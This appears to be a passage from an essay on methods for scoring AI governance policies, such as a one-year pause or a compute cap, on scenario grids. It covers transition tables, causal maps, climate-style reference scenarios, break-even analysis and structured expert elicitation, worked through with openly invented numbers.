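The corrected score uses these probabilities. To fill in a row, the planner uses the estimates of delay, takeoff speed and lead to work out where a world in that cell would end up under the policy. The planner also needs to know how probability is spread within the cell. For example, if a cap triples the length of takeoff, the planner needs the probability that takeoff would last less than four months without the cap, because only then would it stay under a year with it.

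Operations researchers call this kind of problem decision-dependent uncertainty. Suppose a city can reinforce ten bridges before an earthquake. Each bridge either survives or collapses, so there are 1,024 scenarios, and reinforcing a bridge makes the scenarios in which it survives more likely. The city could instead use the earthquake's strength as its state and calculate which bridges would collapse. This would replace the axes with their causes, but would require a good engineering model. With transition probabilities, the city needs only an estimate of how much reinforcement helps each bridge.

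Three axes with two values each make eight cells, so each policy's table has 64 entries. With three values each, there are 27 cells and 729 entries. Many will be zero, since a pause, for example, is unlikely to bring AGI forward. If a policy's effects on the axes are independent, the planner can also estimate each effect separately and multiply the probabilities.

The table records where each world came from, so the planner can score a naturally slow takeoff differently from one that is slow only because of a treaty.

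The main danger is that a full table makes guesses look precise. The planner should fill it in at least twice, once with low estimates of the policy's effects and once with high ones, and check whether the ranking changes. Each package of policies also needs its own table. For example, a pause may shorten takeoff if companies keep buying chips, but not if another policy freezes the chip supply. A planner who applied the two policies' separate tables one after the other would miss this.

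### Drawing a causal map

A causal map shows the steps between a policy and its effects. In a map of a pause, one path might run through research compute to algorithmic progress and timelines. Another might run through the stock of unused chips to takeoff speed. People who disagree about the pause can use the map to find the step they disagree about.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (Clarke et al., 2022) contains the largest published map of this kind for AI. It shows the main disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI, based on a literature review, consultation with experts, and an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map covers routes to advanced AI, takeoff, the effects of safety research, and ways people could lose control. Convergence Analysis counts 26 parameters, each with its own smaller parameters. A planner can represent a strategy as a change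 to one parameter and trace its effects through to the probability of catastrophe.

Planners can draw policies directly on such a map. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) does this with fault trees, which show the combinations of events that lead to a failure, and influence diagrams, which also include decisions. It argues that the diagrams can guide action even without numbers. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends drawing the map as a group and then looking for central events, clusters and feedback loops.

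To score policies, the planner also has to put a probability on every link. A yes-or-no event with four yes-or-no causes needs 16 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. The planner then switches each policy on and off and compares the results.

An arrow in Clarke and colleagues' map shows that one thing is evidence about another, not necessarily that it causes it. Suppose companies usually cut research compute when investors lose confidence in AI. Low research compute is then evidence that companies will soon hire fewer researchers. But if a government imposes the cut, investors may be as confident as before, and hiring may not fall. To find a policy's effect, the planner has to keep only the causal arrows leading out of the policy and ignore whatever normally determines the thing it controls.

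Clarke and colleagues' map also has no loops, so no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. Yet better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and a pause can shrink the lead so much that the government ends the pause. A planner can represent these loops by repeating the map for each period, so that AI's capability in 2027 affects research in 2028. Each extra period adds links to estimate.

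Convergence Analysis calls the method relatively fragile. It takes a lot of work to set up correctly, and a simple diagram is unlikely to capture complex, unprecedented events. One missing arrow can reverse a result. If the planner left out the arrow from a pause to the stock of unused chips, the map would show no hardware overhang, however carefully the group had estimated everything else.

AI can now do much of the work of mapping an argument. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) used language models to turn written arguments into networks of probabilities in minutes instead of weeks. The extraction was imperfect, and newer models would probably do better. But even a perfect map would keep the mistakes in the original argument, so faster extraction is most useful for comparing maps of arguments by people who disagree.

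### Separating policies from the reference scenarios

Climate researchers have a similar problem, because the policies they want to test change the emissions in their scenarios. Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014), in *A new scenario framework for climate change research*, describe a framework that separates three things:

- Shared Socioeconomic Pathways describe trends such as population and economic growth in a world with no climate policy and no damage from climate change.
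- Forcing levels describe how strongly human activity is heating the planet by 2100.
- Shared climate policy assumptions describe the goals of climate policy, the measures governments use, and the obstacles to carrying them out.

Researchers can combine one pathway with several sets of policy assumptions and compare the results. They can also hold the forcing level fixed and ask how much more reaching it would cost if only some countries took part.

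Kriegler and colleagues classify a policy by asking whether governments would adopt it, at the same strictness, in the reference scenario without climate policy. A renewable energy target that a country adopts for energy security is part of the pathway. If the country tightens the target to cut emissions, the tightening is part of the policy layer.

For AI, the reference scenario would include policies that a government would adopt even if it were not trying to manage the risks of advanced AI. These would usually include subsidies for chip factories. Other policies, such as a research compute cap, would go in the policy layer. Export controls are borderline because governments have several reasons for them, so the planner can put them in either layer, but not both.

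The planner would then write a few reference scenarios and a few policy packages. Each package should state whom it covers, when it starts and ends, how inspectors enforce it, and what might prevent enforcement. The planner has to recalculate timelines, takeoff speed and the lead for every pair of scenario and package, because otherwise adding the packages only relabels the fixed grid.

A more basic criticism is that no baseline is free of policy. In *Business-as-Unusual*, Strachan (2011) removed existing British policies from a model of the country's energy system. The estimated long-term cost of cutting emissions depended about as much on whether the baseline included these policies as on the price of fossil fuels. A baseline that includes undisclosed existing policies understates the full cost of cutting emissions, because it leaves out the cost of the cuts those policies produce. Strachan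 recommends using two baselines, one with current policies and one without.

Grant and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, leaving existing policies out of the baseline. By 2020 there were more than 1,200 climate laws and policies, so a baseline with none of them described "an already non-existent world". A new policy looks too expensive against that baseline because the comparison includes the cost of earlier policies. Grant and colleagues would still use a no-policy baseline to judge what existing policies have achieved. To decide whether to go further, they would start from the government's current level of ambition. If the target is already fixed, they would compare different ways of reaching it.

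The newest climate scenarios no longer include a world without climate policy. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) bases its medium scenarios on current policy. According to *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026), one of the seven scenarios keeps 2025 policies in place, and others strengthen them or roll them back. *Global Energy and Climate Model* (IEA, 2025) describes the return of a scenario that the agency dropped in 2020, which counts only measures already in laws and regulations.

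An AI planner should also start from current policy, including voluntary measures. China's stock of chips reflects four years of American export controls, so even a forecast that assumes no slowdown includes the effects of policy. Anthropic already waits 14 days, so by Gould and Bostock's estimates a 60-day rule would add about 89 days to the company's delay instead of 126, provided it would otherwise have kept its own rule.

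Van Vuuren and colleagues point out another limit, which is that they judge their scenarios plausible by assuming that climate change does no damage. This assumption matters most in the hottest scenarios. An AI scenario in which serious accidents happen and governments do nothing has the same weakness. It can be a useful comparison, but the worse the accidents are, the less likely governments are to do nothing.

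### When the cell affects the policy

Policies affect which cell the world is in, but the cell also affects which policies governments adopt. Convergence Analysis notes that an AI accident could act as a warning shot and improve society's response. A pause that has no chance of adoption today might pass easily after such an accident. By contrast, Kriegler and colleagues observe that a world divided into rival blocs could hardly run a global carbon market. Such a world would probably also struggle to run a global pause on AI.

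A planner advising a government that has the power to adopt a policy can score the policy as if the government will adopt it. Someone deciding whether to campaign for the policy has to consider where it is likely to pass. Let q(s) be the extra chance of adoption that the campaign creates in a world that would otherwise be in cell s, and let gain(s) be how much the policy improves that world, including any move to another cell. Then:

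value of the campaign = Σ P₀(s) × q(s) × gain(s)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that takeoff would be slow without a pause and a 40% chance that it would be fast. A pause lowers the score by 0.05 in the slow case and raises it by 0.15 in the fast case. If a government adopted a pause in both cases, the average gain would be 0.03. Now suppose a campaign raises the chance of adoption by 50 percentage points in the fast case, where accidents have alarmed the public, and by only 10 points in the slow case. The campaign raises the score by 0.027 on average, although it leads to a pause only 26% of the time. The average gain from each pause it causes is about 0.10, because most of those pauses happen in the fast case, where a pause helps.

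A pause might instead be easiest to pass when AI is progressing slowly and companies have little to lose. If we swap the 50 and ten points, the campaign is worth −0.009, because the same pause now happens mostly where it does harm.

On a causal map, this is an arrow from accidents to the pause. The planner should keep the arrow when scoring a campaign but remove it when estimating the effect of a pause, to avoid mistaking correlation for causation.

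### Policies that start on a signal

A government can also make a policy conditional on which cell it turns out to be in. It might pass a law now that caps compute only if auditors find that AI has made research four times as fast. To score the law, the planner needs to estimate how often auditors would report that speedup in each cell, including false alarms, and how well the cap would work if it started then.

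If d(s) is the chance that the signal appears in a world that would otherwise be in cell s, then:

score = Σ P₀(s) × [d(s) × U(start on signal, s) + (1 − d(s)) × U(no policy, s)]

For example, suppose again that takeoff has a 60% chance of being slow and a 40% chance of being fast. The signal appears in 80% of the fast cases and 20% of the slow ones. Starting the cap when the signal appears scores 0.42 in a fast case, slightly less than the 0.45 for starting it now, because some time has passed by then. In a slow case, the cap scores 0.60 whenever it starts.

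| Policy | Takeoff would be slow | Takeoff would be fast | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Start now | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Start on the signal | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The law does better than both alternatives because it usually avoids the loss a cap causes in a slow takeoff. But if the signal came so late that starting the cap on it scored less than about 0.34 in the fast case, instead of 0.42, the law would do worse than having no cap.

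In Gan's model, the window for starting a pause can be short. In one version, safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end. If the only aim is to minimise total risk, the best time to begin a one-year pause is then month 9.2. If the government has also promised to keep the hazard below 0.15 a month, the pause has to begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause would not produce enough useful safety research to protect the final models, and a later one would begin after the hazard had passed the limit. A regulator that relied on quarterly reports could miss this window. No starting date would meet the stricter limit of 0.0492 a month.

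The government would also need inspectors and legal powers ready before the signal appeared. Companies might hide evidence that they were close to the threshold, or hurry to finish a large training run before reaching it. The law could therefore change their behaviour even if the signal never appeared. In that case, the planner should replace "no policy" in the formula with a separate score for a world in which the law exists but has not taken effect.

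### Choosing a repair

| Planner's situation | Suitable repair |
|---|---|
| A reasonable model exists, and the main unknown is something policy does not change | Replace the axes with their causes |
| An organisation already uses a grid and has a few important policies to compare | Give each policy a transition table |
| People disagree about how a policy would work, or suspect side effects | Draw a causal map |
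| Several teams need comparable results for many policies | Separate reference scenarios from a policy layer |

Planners can combine these methods. A small team with a week to compare two policies could spend a day drawing a rough causal map, without numbers, to find the effects that matter. It could then fill in transition tables using low and high estimates. A full model would be worth building only if the policies' ranking changed between the low and high estimates and the decision was important enough.

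## A worked comparison of a pause and a research compute cap

Suppose a government can pause the development of more capable AI for a year, cap the share of compute that companies use for capability research, or do neither. The probabilities and scores are invented to show the method, so the result is not evidence for either policy.

The grid's two axes are timelines and takeoff speed. Timelines are short if the Automated Coder arrives before some agreed date, and takeoff is fast if it lasts less than a year. The year-long pause begins just before the Automated Coder would have arrived, so it delays that milestone by a year, and takeoff starts when the pause ends. Chips keep accumulating during the pause. The cap stays in force throughout takeoff.

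### The fixed grid

Each score is the chance that things go well if the world ends up in that cell:

| Cell | Baseline probability | No policy | Pause | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, slow takeoff | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Short timelines, fast takeoff | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Long timelines, slow takeoff | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Long timelines, fast takeoff | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
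| Overall | | 0.5475 | 0.5975 | 0.5775 |

The pause adds 0.05 in every cell and the cap adds 0.03, so the pause ranks first. Both gains may come from giving researchers more time for safety work.

The experts who score the cells have to agree on what governments would do with the extra time. Larsen and Dean think the year gained by a 15% cap would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up a more durable policy. An expert who assumed governments would do this might give the cap more than 0.03.

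### Letting the policies change the probabilities

The planner now fills in a transition table for each policy and gets these probabilities:

| Cell | No policy | Pause | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, slow takeoff | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Short timelines, fast takeoff | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Long timelines, slow takeoff | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Long timelines, fast takeoff | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
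| Chance of long timelines | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Chance of fast takeoff | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Corrected score | 0.5475 | 0.595 | 0.665 |

The pause makes fast takeoff more likely because companies restart with more chips, while the cap makes it less likely by slowing research during takeoff. The corrected score for the pause is 0.15 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.595. The same calculation for the cap gives 0.665, so the ranking reverses.

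The pause's score falls by only 0.0025, because later arrival adds 0.06 and faster takeoff subtracts 0.0625. For the cap, both changes raise the score, by 0.05 and 0.0375. A planner who corrected only the pause's score would see a small drop and might conclude that the fixed grid was good enough.

The test for whether a fixed grid is safe to use would have shown that this comparison might be unreliable. The pause moves 35 percentage points of probability between cells, the cap moves 25, and each policy's scores span 0.45. The errors could therefore be as large as 0.16 for the pause and 0.11 for the cap, while the gap between the two policies on the fixed grid is 0.02.

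### Finding the number that decides the ranking

The 70% chance that the pause leads to a fast takeoff is an assumption, so the planner can instead ask how high that chance would have to be to change the decision. This is called break-even analysis. Sunstein (2015) recommends a framework based on it for financial regulators, who often have to act when any full estimate of costs and benefits would be speculative. Under this framework, regulators quantify what they can, acknowledge what they cannot, and use break-even values to help decide whether to proceed.

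The British government calls a break-even value a switching value. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works one out for an imaginary project with an initial cost of £2 million and a net benefit of £582,000. The project stops being worthwhile if the initial cost reaches £2.582 million, an overrun of 29%. That margin would be thin for an unusual civil engineering project, for which HM Treasury suggests an allowance of up to 66% for over-optimistic cost estimates.

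In the AI example, long timelines are worth 0.20 more than short ones at either takeoff speed, and a fast takeoff is worth 0.25 less than a slow one on either timeline. If f is the chance of a fast takeoff under the pause, and the chance of long timelines stays at 60%, then:

pause's score = 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.60 − 0.25f = 0.77 − 0.25f

The pause beats no policy if f is below 0.89, and beats the cap only if f is below 0.42. Two experts who put f at 0.55 and 0.80 don't need to settle their disagreement to rank the three options, because at both values the cap is best, the pause is second and no policy is worst.

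The baseline chance of a fast takeoff is 0.45, so a pause that didn't affect takeoff speed would score 0.6575, still slightly below the cap. To score above the cap, a pause would have to make a fast takeoff slightly less likely.

A planner could easily get this wrong by calculating f from the baseline probabilities. Without a policy, takeoff is fast in half of the worlds with short timelines and a third of those with long ones. Applying these rates to the pause's 40% chance of short timelines and 60% chance of long ones gives an f of 0.40, and the pause appears to be the better policy, with 0.67. But a scarcity of good research ideas may cause both long timelines and slow takeoff, and a pause does not make ideas scarcer. If a pause does not change takeoff speed, a world that would have had a fast takeoff still has one, a year later.

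### Freezing chip growth

The government may be able to lower f by stopping the stock of chips from growing during the pause. Gan's equations, in which research speed rises with the square root of compute, give an idea of how much this would help.

If chips grow fourfold during the pause, research starts twice as fast when it ends. In the following year, companies do as much research as they would have done in the first 19 months of takeoff without the pause. Any takeoff that would have lasted between 12 and 19 months therefore becomes a fast one. Suppose the chance of a takeoff of that length is 25%, spread evenly over the range:

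| Growth in chips during the pause | Takeoff is fast if it would otherwise have lasted less than | f | Pause's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 19 months | 0.70 | 0.595 |
| Twofold | 15.3 months | 0.57 | 0.628 |
| None | 12 months | 0.45 | 0.658 |

A complete freeze removes nearly all of the cap's advantage, but it would also have drawbacks, such as fewer chips for customers. If those drawbacks reduced the pause's benefit in each cell from 0.05 to 0.03, the pause's score would fall to about 0.638.

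Another way to lower f is to change how the pause ends. Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. If a slow restart brought f down to 0.30, the pause would score 0.695 and beat the cap. But that score would belong to a pause followed by something like a cap, so the planner should give the combination its own column instead of crediting the pause alone.

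### Adding polarity

Now suppose that a contested race, in which the leading projects are so close that they cut corners on safety, lowers the score by 0.15 in every cell. The scores so far already include the chance of such a race without any policy, so the planner only has to subtract the cost of the extra chance that each policy creates. If the pause raises the chance of a contested race by 50 percentage points and the cap raises it by 20, then:

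pause's score = 0.595 − 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.52

cap's score = 0.665 − 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.635

The pause is now worse than no policy, which scores 0.5475. The two score the same if the pause raises the chance of a contested race by about 32 percentage points.

One reason to expect a larger effect from the pause is that it uses up the lead all at once. Gan points out that the first milestone after a pause is delayed by the pause's full length, even if companies later make up some of the time. A rival that needed a year to catch up could do so just as the pause ended.

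However, the pause may not cause both harms in full. AI Impacts notes that how progress resumes after a pause determines both whether there is an overhang and whether a leading company loses its lead. A company causes an overhang only if it catches up after the pause, and if it catches up quickly, it also recovers much of its lead.

Suppose quick catch-up halves the extra chance of a contested race to 25 points. The pause then scores 0.5575. If the company does not catch up at all, f stays at 0.45, the extra chance of a race is 50 points, and the pause scores 0.5825. Both scores are above the 0.5475 for doing nothing, so in this example the pause is worse than doing nothing only if it causes both harms in full. A planner who took the overhang estimate from one expert and the lost-lead estimate from another could combine two incompatible views of how progress resumes.

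### Using ranges

The planner should ask for a range for each shift, because a single number hides how unsure the experts are. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, describe a procedure for clinical trials of treatments for rare diseases, where data are also scarce. Experts answer four questions about each quantity:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
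2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group and answer again alone. An analyst combines the second set of answers. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) say in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that there is evidence that structured methods improve expert judgements, although natural resource managers often still rely on informal methods.

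Questions are easier to answer if they use familiar quantities. Jiang and colleagues suggest asking doctors how many of 20 typical patients would have a given outcome. An AI policy planner could ask, "Out of 100 futures in which the government pauses AI for a year, in how many would takeoff last less than 12 months?"

Suppose the experts' range for the chance of a fast takeoff is 0.50 to 0.85 under the pause and 0.20 to 0.45 under the cap. Leaving polarity aside, the pause scores between 0.5575 and 0.645, and the cap between 0.6275 and 0.69. The score ranges overlap, but the cap scores higher whenever the chance of a fast takeoff is more than 12 percentage points higher under the pause than under the cap. In the central estimates, the difference is 40 points.

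It would be a mistake to test each shift separately, because several depend on the same fact. The cap slows AI progress, and a stock of unused chips speeds it up, only to the extent that research speed responds to compute. If it hardly responded at all, three of the central estimates would change together:

| What changes | Pause | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.595 | 0.665 |
| The pause no longer makes takeoff faster | 0.6575 | 0.665 |
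| The cap no longer makes takeoff slower | 0.595 | 0.6275 |
| The cap no longer delays the Automated Coder | 0.595 | 0.615 |
| All three | 0.6575 | 0.5775 |

The cap still ranks first after any one of the changes, but it falls 0.08 behind the pause when all three happen together. If all three effects shrink by the same proportion, the cap ranks first only while they are more than about 53% as large as the planner's central estimates. Investigating how strongly research responds to compute may therefore be more useful than investigating f.

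### How to get any answer you want

In a fixed grid, people who agree on the cells' scores and probabilities must agree on the ranking. Once they can choose the shifts, that is no longer true. The three planners below use the same baseline and the same 12 cell scores:

| Planner favours | Pause: long timelines, fast takeoff | Cap: long timelines, fast takeoff | Pause's score | Cap's score | No policy's score |
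|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pause | 60%, 40% | 40%, 40% | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.5475 |
| The cap | 60%, 70% | 55%, 30% | 0.595 | 0.665 | 0.5475 |
| No policy | 40%, 80% | 35%, 65% | 0.53 | 0.5375 | 0.5475 |

Each planner's expectations are plausible. The first expects governments to use the pause to write rules that slow takeoff, and companies to evade much of the cap. The second expects an overhang after the pause and good enforcement of the cap. The third expects companies to quickly make up the time lost in a pause, and a court to strike down the cap just as takeoff begins, when companies have large stocks of chips.

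A planner with enough freedom over the shifts can give the pause any score from 0.40 to 0.85, the values in its worst and best cells. This is a serious objection to the method, but going back to the fixed grid would not solve the problem, because setting every shift to zero is also a choice, and in this example it favours the pause.

This can happen even to an honest planner. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers can mislead themselves even if they run only one analysis, because they might have analysed different data differently. A planner who expected the pause to win might see the cap rank first and then check whether 30% was too low an estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff under the cap. If the pause had ranked first, the same planner might never have checked. Each correction could be sensible, but most of them would favour the pause.

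### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to finalize the estimates before anyone calculates the ranking. The planner writes down the definitions of the cells, the questions, the list of experts and the rule for combining answers, then publishes them or gives them to someone outside the project. Jiang and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends registering an elicitation in advance. The planner can correct an error later, but should publish the original ranking next to the new one and explain the change.

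One group should score the cells and another should estimate the shifts. Someone who knows that a slow takeoff with long timelines scores 0.80 can make a favoured policy look better by estimating a shift towards that cell. Dividing the work also makes double counting less likely.

Separation is imperfect, because most AI experts already know that a high chance of fast takeoff counts against a policy. The planner can make it harder for experts to see how their answers affect the ranking by asking about causes, such as how much the stock of chips would grow during a pause or how much faster research would go with four times the compute. The planner then converts the answers into shifts using a formula chosen in advance. This also ensures that the pause and the cap rely on the same assumption about compute.

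Jiang and colleagues advise recruiting experts with no role in the trial, and warn that those most eager to take part may have unusually strong opinions. They suggest choosing experts at random where possible and recording why others decline. Long experience and many publications are poor predictors of accurate estimates. Many of the best-informed people on AI policy either work for companies that a cap would restrict or have publicly proposed one of the policies, so the planner should at least show how the ranking changes when each group is left out.

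Finally, the planner should publish break-even values with the scores, so that readers who reject an estimate can see whether it matters. Each row below changes one input. The first three leave polarity out, and the last two add the race cost for one policy at a time:

| Input | Central estimate | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fast takeoff under the pause | 70% | The pause beats the cap below 42% and loses to no policy above 89% |
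| Chance of fast takeoff under the cap | 30% | The cap loses to the pause above 58% and to no policy above 77% |
| Benefit of the pause within each cell | 0.05 | The pause beats the cap above 0.12 |
| Extra chance of a contested race from the pause | 50 points | The pause loses to no policy above 32 points |
| Extra chance of a contested race from the cap | 20 points | The cap loses to no policy above 78 points |

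Readers can also check whether a shift fits the forecast behind it. A one-year delay can move 30 percentage points from short to long timelines only if the forecast gives a 30% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive in the last year before the boundary. If that chance were 10%, the pause would move 10 points, and its score without polarity would fall from 0.595 to 0.555, barely above the score for doing nothing.
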